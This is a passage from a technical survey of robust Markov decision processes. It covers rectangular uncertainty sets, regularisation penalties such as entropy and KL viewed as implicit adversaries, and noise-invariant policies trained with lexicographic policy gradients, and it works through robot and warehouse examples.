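Anyone who could compute the worst-case return could therefore tell whether such a round trip exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the condition on incoming roads, which links the choices at different towns, even though the set is convex and defined by simple linear constraints. Without that condition, the set would be s-rectangular and value iteration would find the worst-case return.

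When the kernel is known, the agent's problem is easy because it can choose its action in each state independently. A rectangular set gives the adversary the same freedom, so for a fixed policy, the adversary's problem is an ordinary MDP whose actions are transition distributions. Without rectangularity, finding the best policy can be NP-hard even when the set contains only two kernels.

Uncertain rewards are easier to handle than uncertain transitions. If the transition kernel is known, the expected return is a sum of the rewards, weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Grand-Clément shows that a stationary policy is then optimal for any closed and bounded set of rewards, rectangular or not, provided the agent does not use the rewards it receives to infer the true reward function. For a finite list of candidate rewards, linear programming finds the policy. The problem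 becomes hard again if the adversary chooses rewards and transitions together and the reward depends on the next state, because the adversary's objective then multiplies one unknown by another. In that case, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even for a convex s-rectangular set.

### Whether a weaker condition would do

Several theorems in Grand-Clément's notes largely rule out a looser condition with the same benefits. For a closed convex set, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct robust value for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. The set must also be s-rectangular if we require only that, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from all starting points. If that policy must also be deterministic, the set has to be sa-rectangular.

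The proofs use the same kind of conflict as the example with places A and B. If a set links two states, some rewards make the worst kernel for one state different from the worst kernel for the other, and the guarantee fails for those rewards.

These theorems leave a gap, because they require the guarantee to hold for all rewards, including rewards that depend on the next state. Many problems have rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and some non-rectangular sets are then just as convenient. One is the factor model of Goyal and Grand-Clément, with its shared factors w and fixed weights u. In state s, after action a, the adversary minimises

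r(s,a) + γ × Σᵢ uᵢ(s,a) × [Σ wᵢ(s') V(s')].

The terms in brackets do not depend on s or a, so the same factors are worst for every state and action. The kernel P* therefore belongs to the set, and the earlier proof of optimality applies. If the reward depended on the next state, it would appear inside the brackets, and the worst factors could differ between states.

### The charge of conservatism

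The main objection to rectangular sets is that they let the adversary choose the worst perturbation everywhere at once, as with the two windy stretches earlier. The resulting error grows with the length of the path. Suppose there are ten narrow stretches, five with a drop on the left and five with a drop on the right. A steady wind blows from one side. Where it pushes towards the drop, the robot falls with probability 0.2, and elsewhere the robot is safe. Whichever way the wind blows, the robot faces danger on five stretches and gets across with probability 0.8^5, or 0.33. A rectangular set allows a harmful wind on all ten, which lowers the probability to 0.8^10, or 0.11. With forty stretches, split evenly in the same way, the rectangular set gives a probability that is too low by a factor of 87.

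Sets built from data have the same weakness. If the designer estimates the transition probabilities for 50 state-action pairs from separate samples, the errors will rarely all point in the harmful direction, but a rectangular set always includes the kernel in which they do.

One reply is to cap the number of deviations. Grand-Clément lists a model of this type, called "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", among the non-rectangular sets that remain tractable under additional assumptions. If at most two stretches can be windy, the robot crosses with probability at least 0.8², or 0.64, however long the path is. Suppose the agent can see when a deviation has occurred. The designer can then add the number of remaining deviations, k, to the description of the state, and the Bellman equation becomes

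V(s,k) = max over a of min{nominal step to V(·,k), worst step to V(·,k − 1)}.

At each step the adversary either follows the nominal model or uses one of its K allowed deviations. The contraction proof still holds, but the state space becomes K + 1 times larger because the state must include the number of deviations left. The designer also has to justify the choice of K, which requires the kind of knowledge about the disturbance that the first view relies on.

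The factor model is another reply, but its benefit is indirect. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that a policy has the same worst case over a factor set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it, so linking the states does not in itself raise the robust value. The gain comes from having fewer unknowns, which can narrow the range of distributions in each state. A designer who could narrow those ranges another way would get the same benefit from an ordinary sa-rectangular set.

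Other researchers have tried to solve non-rectangular problems directly. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues that the general hardness result does not apply to one useful class, in which a single budget limits the combined size of all deviations from the nominal kernel. Policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, also exist for non-rectangular sets. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that some of them can evaluate the worst case to global optimality, but that this requires significant computation.

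The same paper uses a different method for problems in which only the long-run average reward per step counts. It starts from a learning algorithm with sublinear regret. Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with an agent that knew the true kernel from the start, and it is sublinear if the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The regret of the UCRL2 algorithm, for example, grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If it is about 100 after 10,000 steps, it is about 1,000 after a million, so the loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The learner's average reward therefore approaches the best possible for whatever kernel the adversary has fixed. Since no policy can guarantee a higher average, the learner is robust-optimal.

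This removes the need to link or separate the adversary's choices, but the result depends on conditions that many robust problems do not meet. The kernel must stay fixed, and mistakes made while learning must not matter in the long run. The guarantee for UCRL2 also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. The robot by the ledge violates this assumption because it cannot get up after a fall. Even if it could get up, its early mistakes would still count if rewards were discounted.

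### What the adversary remembers and sees

Whether a rectangular set is too cautious also depends on whether the disturbance can change during a run. Grand-Clément gives an example with two rooms, where the agent makes no decisions and earns 1 each time it stays in the same room. One kernel always sends the agent to the first room, another always sends it to the second, and the adversary may mix them. If the adversary must keep the same mixture throughout, the return for γ = 0.9 is at least 4.99. If the adversary can change the kernel at every step, it always sends the agent to the other room, and the return is zero. The worst-case return over the smallest rectangular set that contains these kernels is also zero.

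A general result explains why the last two results agree. Suppose the adversary chooses anew at each step, after seeing the current state and the agent's action. Grand-Clément proves that any closed set then has the same robust value as the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it, and that a stationary policy is optimal. If the adversary sees the state but must choose before the agent acts, the same equality holds with the smallest s-rectangular set instead. The agent may then have to randomise, but it never needs memory.

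A rectangular set exactly describes a disturbance that can change in this way, such as gusts that turn from step to step. The criticism that rectangular sets are too conservative therefore does not apply to such gusts, though it does apply to a steady wind.

The adversary may also have to choose its perturbation before it sees the current state. This makes no difference for a rectangular set. For other sets, the adversary knows only the probability that the agent is in each state, and a stationary policy may no longer be optimal. In one example with γ = 0.5, the agent starts in either of two states with equal probability, and the best stationary policy guarantees 0.3. A policy that changes its action probabilities after the first step guarantees 0.3125, because the adversary knows less about the agent's state at the start than later.

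Whether the Bellman equation is valid also depends on the agent's memory. Wang, Si, Blanchet and Zhou (2023) studied how the information available to each side affects this, and Grand-Clément adapts the fork example from their work. With two possible arrangements, the Bellman equation gives the lower of the two values, 2.37. That value is wrong only if the agent can remember and the arrangement is permanent. A designer who uses dynamic programming should check what each side can observe and change, as well as whether the set is rectangular.

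The table summarises the guarantees for closed sets. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the adversary chooses one kernel for the whole run. All entries concern the set the designer chose, whether or not it contains the real kernel.

| Structure | Bellman equation gives the robust value | Some stationary policy is optimal | Some deterministic policy is optimal | One policy is optimal from every start | Computation |
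|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One minimisation per state-action pair in each round |
| s-rectangular and convex | Yes | Yes | Not always | Yes | One small game per state in each round |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Only among stationary policies | Not always | Not always | Yes, among stationary policies | As above, for the best stationary policy |
| Factor model, reward independent of next state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One minimisation per factor in each round |
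| General set | Not always | Not always | Not always | Not always | NP-hard, even for evaluating one policy |
| Any set, adversary chooses at each step after seeing state and action | Yes, for the smallest sa-rectangular set around it | Yes | Yes | Yes | As for sa-rectangular sets |
| Any set, adversary chooses at each step after seeing the state only | Yes, for the smallest s-rectangular set around it | Yes | Not always | Yes | As for s-rectangular sets |
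| Known transitions, uncertain rewards | Not always | Yes | Not always | Not always | Linear programming for a finite list of rewards |

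## The case for regularising instead of modelling the disturbance

Rectangular sets make the worst case computable, but computing it still requires solving a minimisation for every state in every round. Supporters of the third view on choosing a perturbation model replace that minimisation with a penalty. They train the agent on the nominal model and subtract a term from the return. In the most common versions, this term is larger when the policy concentrates on a few actions. Many popular algorithms already include such a term, usually to encourage exploration or stabilise learning. For some penalties, maximising the penalised return provably also maximises the worst-case return over an uncertainty set, even if the designer never specified that set.

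### From a ball of rewards to a penalty

The simplest proof concerns uncertain rewards. Suppose a robot must choose once between two routes with nominal rewards of 1 and 0.9. The true rewards may differ from these by δ₁ and δ₂, and the designer assumes only that √(δ₁² + δ₂²) is at most α = 0.5. If the robot takes the routes with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the disturbance changes its expected reward by π₁δ₁ + π₂δ₂. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this sum is never below −α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ = √(π₁² + π₂²). The adversary reaches that limit by cutting each reward in proportion to the probability of the route. Therefore

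worst-case reward = nominal reward − α‖π‖.

A robot that always takes the first route has ‖π‖ = 1 and a worst-case reward of 0.5. If it takes the first route with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/7, ‖π‖ falls to 5/7. The nominal reward is then 0.957 and the penalty is 0.357. This leaves a worst-case reward of 0.6, which is the best any policy can guarantee. The adversary cuts the first route's reward by 0.4 and the second's by 0.3, so both routes are worth 0.6.

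The penalty depends on the norm the designer uses to measure the disturbance. If it is the L_p norm, the penalty uses the dual norm L_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Under the L∞ norm, each reward can fall by 0.5 independently of the other. The dual norm is the sum of the action probabilities, which is always 1, so the penalty is the same for every policy and the robot keeps to the first route. Under the L1 norm, the adversary has a total of 0.5 to divide between the routes, and the robot's best response is to choose between them by tossing a coin.

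*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) extended this argument from single decisions to whole MDPs, and *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) added learning algorithms. If the transitions are known and the adversary chooses rewards separately in each state, the robust value of a policy satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation with a penalty subtracted in each state. The penalty is the largest loss the adversary can inflict there within the set, and for a ball it is again α‖π‖. Because the transitions do not change, the agent can learn from the nominal simulator alone, whereas some earlier robust methods had to simulate every candidate model and update the policy on the worst outcome.

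### One budget for all states

A separate ball for each state lets the adversary spend its full budget everywhere at once. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, use a single ball for the whole reward function. Let d(s,a) be the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The return is the sum of d(s,a) × r(s,a), so the same inequality applies, with d in place of π:

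robust return = nominal return − α‖d‖.

With γ = 0.9, the entries of d add up to 10. A policy that stays in one state and repeats one action has ‖d‖ = 10 and loses 10α. A policy that splits its visits equally among four states, with one action in each, has four entries of 2.5, so ‖d‖ = 5 and it loses only 5α. With a separate ball of radius α in each state, both policies would lose 10α. An agent can therefore reduce its loss under the shared budget by spreading its visits over many states, but under separate budgets it can do so only by mixing its actions within each state.

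This penalty is harder to optimise because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent visits the others, so value iteration no longer works. Gadot and colleagues use a policy-gradient method instead and prove that its distance from the optimum after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k, for L_p norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity.

They tested the method on a small problem whose true rewards came from a normal distribution with correlations unknown to the agent. They averaged the worst five per cent of the returns over 1,000 draws. The shared ball gave a better average than separate balls and was less sensitive to the choice of radius. In two simulated control tasks, they added a penalised zone and changed its extent after training. When the change was large, their method outperformed both a standard algorithm and domain randomisation, even though domain randomisation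 was trained on varied rewards.

### When the transitions are uncertain

For uncertain transitions, the harm depends on how much the agent loses by arriving in one state instead of another. A change δ(s'|a) in a transition probability alters the value of the current state by γ × π(a) × v(s') × δ(s'|a). If the changes lie in an L2 ball of radius α_P, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a penalty of

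γ × α_P × ‖π‖ × ‖v‖.

Derman and colleagues call the result "twice regularised" because the penalty depends on both the policy and the value function. The algorithm must therefore update the penalty at each iteration as the value function changes.

This simple formula makes the adversary too strong. The ball includes changes that do not add up to zero, so some probability can disappear. Suppose the designer sets α_P = 0.05 for the hurrying robot on the ledge path and allows no uncertainty after a fall. The robot's value drops from 5.26 to 4.26, but it would drop only to 4.51 if the changes had to add up to zero. The error can be much worse when all values are high. If every next state is worth 100, shifting probability between them does no harm, but ‖v‖ is large and so is the penalty. Requiring the changes to add up to zero replaces ‖v‖ with the norm of the values' deviations from their mean,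 which is zero in this case. According to Derman and colleagues, Kumar and coauthors required every kernel to be a true probability distribution in 2022, which made the policies less conservative but took more computation.

The convergence proof also limits the radius. One condition requires α_P to be less than (1 − γ)/(γ√S), where S is the number of states. For γ = 0.9 and 100 states, the limit is 0.011. Derman and colleagues say that the meaning of a second condition is unclear, but its formula reduces to the smallest nominal transition probability from the state. If the nominal model gives even one transition zero probability, as when a creeping robot never falls or an agent on a grid moves only to neighbouring squares, no positive radius meets this condition. The method may still work in such problems, but this proof does not cover them.

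### Several agents

McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, prove a similar equivalence for games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy, and in a robust equilibrium each player judges its options by its own worst case. If the adversary chooses rewards separately in each state, the robust equilibria are exactly the ordinary equilibria of a game with a penalty for each player.

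The penalised game can still be hard to solve. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly. But if the players guard against different errors in the rewards, their worst-case payoffs may no longer sum to zero. McMahan and colleagues show that a suitable choice of the two uncertainty sets can turn a zero-sum game into any two-player game. Finding a robust equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. This holds even for a single round of play in which the adversary chooses each reward independently.

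The difficulty disappears if each penalty splits into one term for each player's policy. A player cannot influence the term for the opponent's policy, so that term doesn't affect its choice, and the rest forms a zero-sum game again. If the terms are strongly convex, this game is solvable in polynomial time.

### What maximum-entropy learning guarantees

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses the most common penalty, which was not derived from any uncertainty set. At each step, it adds to the reward a coefficient times the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a) ln π(a). Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. Researchers had often observed that policies trained this way cope well with disturbances. Eysenbach and Levine set out to prove this, using a coefficient of 1, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*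 (2021).

Their first theorem applies to any policy that gives every action a positive probability. The policy's return, including the entropy bonus, equals its lowest expected return over a set of alternative rewards r̃. The set contains every r̃ for which ln Σ exp(r(a) − r̃(a)), summed over the steps and averaged over the policy's behaviour, stays within a limit. The worst reward in the set is r(s,a) − ln π(a|s).

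The second theorem, about transitions, is weaker. It assumes positive rewards and a run of T steps, and the agent must train on a different reward:

r̄ = (1/T) × ln r + the entropy of the next state.

For every transition kernel in a certain set, the policy's return on the original reward r is at least T × exp(J̄), where J̄ is its return on r̄ in the nominal model. Both returns include the entropy bonus. A corollary gives the same lower bound for the return on r without the bonus when an adversary disturbs both rewards and transitions.

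So, as Eysenbach and Levine stress, the theorem does not show that an agent trained on r is robust for r. To compute r̄, the designer must also know how random the transitions are, unless they are equally random everywhere. The theorem does not cover the robot on the ledge path, because the robot earns zero reward after a fall and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The set of kernels is also unusual. Its size is T times the average combined entropy of the policy and the transitions, so a larger entropy coefficient gives a larger set. But the measured distance from a kernel to itself is not zero. With two actions and two next states, each possible after either action, it is ln 4, or 1.39, per step. The combined entropy reaches 1.39 only if the actions and the next states are all equally likely, so in every other case the training kernel lies outside the set. Eysenbach and Levine also note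 that their result may not extend to more conventional sets, such as KL balls.

Their experiments support the practical claim better than the theorem does. They trained a simulated robot arm to insert a peg, then searched for the worst displacement of the hole. Maximum-entropy and standard learning both succeeded almost every time for small displacements, but at 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy solved the task. It had learned many routes to the hole, while the standard policy always took the same one. When they pushed a puck off course mid-run, only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient coped with the bigger pushes. A further test, on adversarial rewards, is weaker evidence because it used the reward r − ln π(a|s), whose expected total is what maximum-entropy learning maximises.

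### Which rewards each penalty guards against

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives the worst-case rewards for a family of penalties and shows that the entropy bonus guards only against increases in reward. In the example with two routes, an entropy coefficient of 1 leads the robot to take the first route with probability 0.525. The worst rewards in the set are 1.644 for both routes, so the guarantee is higher than either nominal reward. It does not help a designer who fears that the true rewards are lower than expected, because the set excludes even the nominal rewards.

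A KL penalty is more informative. It measures how far the policy departs from a reference policy π₀, with strength 1/β. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward for action a, with a negative number for an increase. The adversary must satisfy

Σ π₀(a) × exp(β × Δ(a)) ≤ 1

in every state, and its worst choice is Δ(a) = (1/β) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). It cuts the reward for actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does, and it has to raise the reward for others in return.

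If the reference policy takes both routes equally often and β = 1, the robot again chooses the first route with probability 0.525, because the KL penalty differs from the entropy bonus only by a constant. The adversary now cuts the first reward by 0.049 and raises the second by 0.051, so both equal 0.951. The policy is the same, but its guarantee is different and now covers the nominal rewards.

The reference policy π₀ determines which reward errors a KL penalty mainly protects against. With β = 1, the adversary cannot cut the reward for an action by more than ln(1/π₀(a)). This limit is 0.69 for an action that the reference policy takes half the time and 4.61 for one that it takes one per cent of the time. The adversary can cut the reward for the rarer action by 3 if it raises the rewards for all the others by 0.21. The penalty therefore protects mainly against overestimated rewards for actions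 that the reference policy rarely takes. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that protection against reward errors is particularly relevant when the reward is learned, for example from human preferences.

The table compares the penalties on the two routes. The ball radius is 0.5, the entropy coefficient is 1 and β is 1.

| Penalty or set | Probability of first route | Worst-case rewards | Guaranteed reward |
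|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 and 0.900 | 1.000, if the nominal rewards are correct |
| L∞ ball | 1.000 | 0.500 and 0.400 | 0.500 |
| L2 ball | 0.571 | 0.600 and 0.600 | 0.600 |
| L1 ball | 0.500 | 0.700 and 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Entropy | 0.525 | 1.644 and 1.644 | 1.644 |
| KL, reference (0.5, 0.5) | 0.525 | 0.951 and 0.951 | 0.951 |
| KL, reference (0.9, 0.1) | 0.909 | 0.990 and 0.990 | 0.990 |

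The guarantees show that a designer who picks a penalty also picks a perturbation model. The designer may not be able to tell which one, because different sets of perturbations can lead to the same penalty. For KL and entropy penalties, Derman and colleagues derive sets in which the adversary's options change with the policy. Brekelmans and colleagues obtain a larger set with a different shape for the same KL objective. Since each guarantee refers to a different set, the guarantees cannot be used to rank the methods.

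An unsuitable penalty can also make the agent less safe. Suppose hurrying along the ledge ends in a fall with probability 0.15 in the nominal model, so that creeping is clearly better. A very strong entropy bonus would still make the robot hurry about half the time. If the true probability of a fall is 0.3, this policy earns 3.19, while a robot trained without a penalty would creep and earn 5. A moderate bonus does less damage. In a navigation task by Eysenbach and Levine, the maximum-entropy policy kept close to one course near obstacles that reduced its reward and varied its route only where there was room. But the bonus encourages variety, which is of little use if only one action is safe. These policy penalties also don't address sensor noise. Researchers handle that with penalties that make the policy respond smoothly to its observations.

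### What the penalty saves

Defenders of regularisation can accept that every penalty implies a perturbation model. They can choose the set of perturbations they want and derive the penalty from it, as Derman and colleagues do. With that penalty, optimising against the set takes little computation. The table shows Derman and colleagues' average computing times on a five-by-five grid and for one learning step of a neural network that balances a pole on a cart.

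| Task | No robustness | Penalty | Explicit worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating one policy on the grid | 0.008 s | 0.02 s | 54.8 s |
| Finding the best policy on the grid | 0.01 s | 0.03 s | 118.6 s |
| One learning step, pole on cart | 0.25 ms | 0.83 ms | 7.69 ms |

On the grid, the penalty and the explicit worst case gave the same value for the policy under evaluation, as the theory predicts. In three simulated control tasks with altered physics, the penalised agents performed about as well as agents trained against an explicit worst case. Both kinds of agent usually did better than agents trained with standard learning, but not when the pole's mass changed.

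The time saved on the grid is weak evidence about the speed of robust methods in general. The penalty is the exact solution of the minimisation that the slow method solves numerically, so any robust method that used the formula would be just as fast. Specialised algorithms also exist for some other sets. For L1 balls, Derman and colleagues cite one whose computation per round exceeds that of ordinary value iteration only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of state-action pairs.

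In principle, a penalty can reproduce the robust solution for any set of rewards, even one with no convenient formula. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for every set of rewards, maximum-entropy learning finds a robust-optimal policy under some reward function. The proof uses the logarithm of the robust-optimal policy as the reward function, so the designer would have to solve the robust problem first.

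## The case for policies that do not depend on the noise kernel

Penalties on the choice of actions do not protect against sensor noise, and a designer who wants to simulate that noise in training often does not know its kernel. Supporters of the fourth view reply that some policies behave the same way under every kernel. The designer can steer the agent towards those policies and limit how much return it gives up. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2024) provides a theory of such policies and a method for training them.

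### What noise does to a policy

A policy is a table with one row of action probabilities for each state. When the true state is x, the agent acts on row y with probability T(y|x), so each row of the disturbed policy is a weighted average of the original rows:

⟨π,T⟩(x,u) = Σ_y T(y|x) × π(y,u),

where u is an action. The robustness regret is the return lost to the noise, ρ(π,T) = J(π) − J(⟨π,T⟩). Jarne Ornia and colleagues call a policy maximally robust if its regret is zero or less.

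Suppose a warehouse robot works in four zones. Zones 1 and 2 are aisles, and zones 3 and 4 are ramps. After each step it goes to a zone drawn at random, with equal probabilities, whatever it has just done. Creeping earns 0.5 everywhere. Hurrying earns 1 in an aisle but −1 on a ramp, where the robot spills its load. If γ = 0.9 and the starting zone is also random, the return is

J = 5 + 1.25 × (h₁ + h₂) − 3.75 × (h₃ + h₄),

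where h₁ to h₄ are the probabilities of hurrying in each zone. The best policy hurries in the aisles and creeps on the ramps, for a return of 7.5.

The sensor sometimes reports a neighbouring zone. It confuses zones 1 and 2 with probability 0.2 in either direction, zones 3 and 4 with the same probability, and zones 2 and 3 with probability 0.1. The best policy now creeps on one step in ten in zone 2 and hurries on one step in ten in zone 3. Its return falls to 7.0, so its regret is 0.5. For any policy in this warehouse, the regret under neighbour noise is 0.5 × (h₂ − h₃). Confusing the two aisles does not change the average return, because it adds as much hurrying in one aisle as it removes from the other, and the same is true of the ramps.

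### Four nested sets of policies

The central result of Jarne Ornia and colleagues is a chain of inclusions, which holds for every noise kernel T:

constant policies ⊆ fixed points of T ⊆ zero-disadvantage policies ⊆ maximally robust policies.

A policy π is a fixed point of T if the noise leaves it unchanged, so that ⟨π,T⟩ = π. Every constant policy is a fixed point, because its rows are identical and averaging them gives the same row.

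The noise disadvantage of a policy in state x is

D(x) = V(x) − Σ_u ⟨π,T⟩(x,u) × Q(x,u),

where Q(x,u) is the expected return from taking action u in x and following π without noise from then on. It measures the cost of a single noisy decision. At a fixed point, the noisy decision has the same probabilities as the intended one, so the sum equals V(x) and the disadvantage is zero in every state.

To prove the last inclusion, suppose that D(x) = 0 in every state. Then one noisy decision followed by the value V is worth V, so V solves the Bellman equation of the disturbed policy. The contraction argument used earlier for robust values shows that this equation has only one solution. V is therefore also the value function of the disturbed policy, so the two returns are equal and the regret is zero.

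Each set can be strictly larger than the one before it. In an earlier version of the paper, Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe a problem with two actions that are equally good everywhere. A policy that takes one action in half the states and the other action in the rest is not a fixed point of uniform noise, but the noise does not reduce its return. They also point out that a policy can have zero regret even if it has a disadvantage in a state it never visits.

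Gains and losses from the noise can also cancel. Suppose the warehouse robot hurries only in zone 1. Neighbour noise makes it creep there on one step in five, which loses 0.1 per visit, and hurry in zone 2 on one step in five, which gains 0.1 per visit. Its return is therefore 6.25 with or without the noise.

The sets also differ in what the designer must know to identify them. Identifying the maximally robust and zero-disadvantage policies requires knowing the kernel, the rewards and the transitions. Identifying the fixed points requires only the kernel, and identifying the constant policies requires none of these. Only the constant policies are unaffected by every kernel, because if a policy has different action distributions in states x and y, a sensor that reports y in state x changes how the agent acts there.

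### How the kernel determines its fixed points

A noise kernel defines a Markov chain in which each step goes from a state to the state that the sensor reports there. This chain describes which states the sensor confuses, not how the robot moves. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain cannot leave and within which it can get from any state to any other.

If there is only one recurrent class, the constant policies are the only fixed points. The proof follows the probability of a single action under a fixed point:

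1. Take the state where this probability is highest. Because the policy is a fixed point, the probability there is an average of the probabilities in the states that the sensor may report.
2. None of those probabilities is higher than the average, so all of them must equal it.
3. The same argument applies to each of those states in turn, so it covers every state that the chain can reach, including the whole recurrent class.
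4. Starting from the state with the lowest probability leads to the same class. The highest and lowest probabilities are therefore equal, and the policy is constant.

With several recurrent classes, a fixed point can have different action probabilities in each. In a state outside the classes, the action probabilities are an average of those in the classes, weighted by the chance that the chain ends up in each class. Jarne Ornia and colleagues state the result for chains in which every state can reach every other, but a single recurrent class is enough. For example, a broken sensor that always reports zone 1 also leaves only the constant policies as fixed points.

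In the warehouse, neighbour noise links all four zones, so only constant policies are fixed points. The best of these, always creeping, has a return of 5. If the sensor never confused zones 2 and 3, the aisles would form one class and the ramps another. A policy of hurrying in the aisles and creeping on the ramps would then be a fixed point, and the robot would keep its full return of 7.5.

Whether a kernel has any fixed points besides the constant policies depends only on which confusions are possible, not on how likely they are. If the sensor confused zones 2 and 3 once in a million readings, the best policy would no longer be a fixed point, although its regret would be only 0.000005. A designer who accepted only fixed points would give up a third of the return to avoid that regret.

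### Whether a reward can leave only the fixed points

Jarne Ornia and colleagues add a corollary about ergodic problems, in which the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy. They claim that there is a reward function that makes every policy maximally robust, and another that makes only the fixed points maximally robust. The first claim is correct, since all policies have the same return when every step earns the same reward. The second is false as stated.

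The proof starts from a policy that is not a fixed point and finds a state x* and an action u* whose probability the noise changes. It then defines a reward function that is nonzero only for taking u* in x*. This function depends on the chosen policy, but the corollary requires a single reward function that works for all such policies. The noise may change a different policy only in other states, where this reward function is zero and would not reflect the change.

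The proof also assumes that noise lowers the return, but noise may raise it. A policy that takes u* everywhere except in x* earns nothing without noise, so noise cannot lower its return. Its regret is therefore zero or less, which makes it maximally robust under the definition. The worst policy in the warehouse, which moves slowly in the aisles and fast on the ramps, also counts as maximally robust, because neighbour noise raises its return from −2.5 to −2.0.

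Requiring a regret of exactly zero does not repair the definition in general. It works in a two-state example, where Jarne Ornia and colleagues find a reward function under which every non-constant policy has a non-zero regret. In the warehouse, however, the transitions do not depend on the robot's actions, so the regret is a weighted sum of h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ for any rewards. Setting this sum to zero still leaves at least three of the four probabilities free to vary. A constant policy has only one free probability, so there are always non-constant policies with zero regret.

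The training method does not rely on this corollary. The corollary's failure even supports the fourth view, because it means an agent can often have zero regret without ignoring its observations.

### Training with two priorities

The method is called lexicographically robust policy gradient (LRPG). In a lexicographic ordering, the second criterion matters only between candidates that tie on the first. LRPG first looks for a high return when there is no noise. Then, among the policies that come close to that return, it looks for one that depends as little as possible on the sensor readings.

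Since the true kernel is unknown, the designer picks a design kernel T̃ whose only fixed points are the constant policies. The measure of dependence is

K(π) = ½ × Σ_x μ(x) × Σ_u (π(x,u) − ⟨π,T̃⟩(x,u))²,

where μ(x) is the long-run share of time that the agent spends in state x. K is zero only for constant policies, and these are fixed points of every kernel, including the true one.

To reduce K, the algorithm draws a state y from the design kernel at each step and moves the action probabilities in the current state x slightly towards those in y. On its own, this would gradually make all the rows the same. The lexicographic method that holds it back comes from Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Let k₁ be the return that the agent reaches when it trains for return alone, and let ε be the return that the designer is willing to give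 up. The algorithm then works to increase

−K(π) + λ × (J(π) − k₁ + ε).

The multiplier λ rises whenever the return is below k₁ − ε, which gives the return more weight in the update, and otherwise falls towards zero. The learning rate for K also shrinks faster than that for the return, so the agent effectively optimises the return, the more important objective, first. The multiplier method requires a positive tolerance ε because some policy must have a return strictly above k₁ − ε. Skalse and colleagues let the tolerance shrink to zero during training, while LRPG can keep it fixed as the amount of return the agent may give up for robustness.

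Theorem 6 of Jarne Ornia and colleagues makes two main assumptions:

- Under every policy, the agent keeps returning to every state and does not move through them in a fixed cycle.
- The chosen learning algorithm, when it trains for return alone, converges with probability one to a local or global optimum.

By the theorem, LRPG then converges with probability one to a policy that minimises K among those whose return is within ε of that optimum. If the optimum is only local, the minimum is over a neighbourhood of it. The published inequality is reversed, so it puts an upper limit on the return, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.

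The assumption about returning to every state excludes irreversible accidents, such as the fall from the ledge path after which the robot cannot get up, and the work's motivating example of a robot destroyed by one wrong action. The assumption about convergence is easier to defend. Skalse and colleagues give conditions under which two standard algorithms satisfy it. Under these conditions, A2C reaches a local optimum, and a version of PPO with very wide neural networks comes close to a global optimum.

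The proof also has a gap. It shows that the update for K converges when the policy is a table, and then relies on a theorem of Skalse and colleagues to combine the two objectives. That theorem requires all the objectives to have the same form, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that theirs do not. They argue instead that both objectives are invex, meaning that every stationary point is a global optimum, and that any combination of them must be invex too. But a combination of invex functions need not be invex. For example, ln(1 + x²) and ln(1 + (x − 10)²) each have one stationary point, a minimum, but their sum also has a local maximum at x = 5. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' theorem may still be true, but its proof needs a further argument.

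### What the design kernel changes

Where the theorem applies, it guarantees for every admissible design kernel that training converges and that the policy loses at most ε of the noise-free return. This loss is relative to the optimum that the underlying algorithm reaches, so if that optimum is only local, the policy may fall much further short of the best policy.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues add a guarantee that a trained policy at distance *a* from the nearest constant policy is at most *a* from the nearest fixed point of the true kernel, whatever that kernel is. This follows directly from the inclusions. The guarantee bounds a distance between policies, but the robot's return can still fall sharply if a small change in behaviour leads to a serious accident.

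The policy and its return under real noise do depend on the design kernel, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues say there is in general no bound on how far apart the policies from two kernels can be. Suppose the warehouse designer sets ε = 0.5. With the uniform design kernel, under which every zone is equally likely to be reported, LRPG produces a policy that hurries with probability 0.8 in both aisles and never on the ramps. With neighbour noise as the design kernel, the probabilities in the aisles are 0.89 and 0.71. Both policies have a return of 7.0 without noise.

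The table shows what happens when the real noise is neighbour noise. In the last column, hurrying on a ramp wrecks equipment and earns −19 instead of −1.

| Policy | No noise | Neighbour noise, ramp reward −1 | Neighbour noise, ramp reward −19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without noise | 7.50 | 7.00 | 2.50 |
| LRPG, uniform design kernel | 7.00 | 6.60 | 3.00 |
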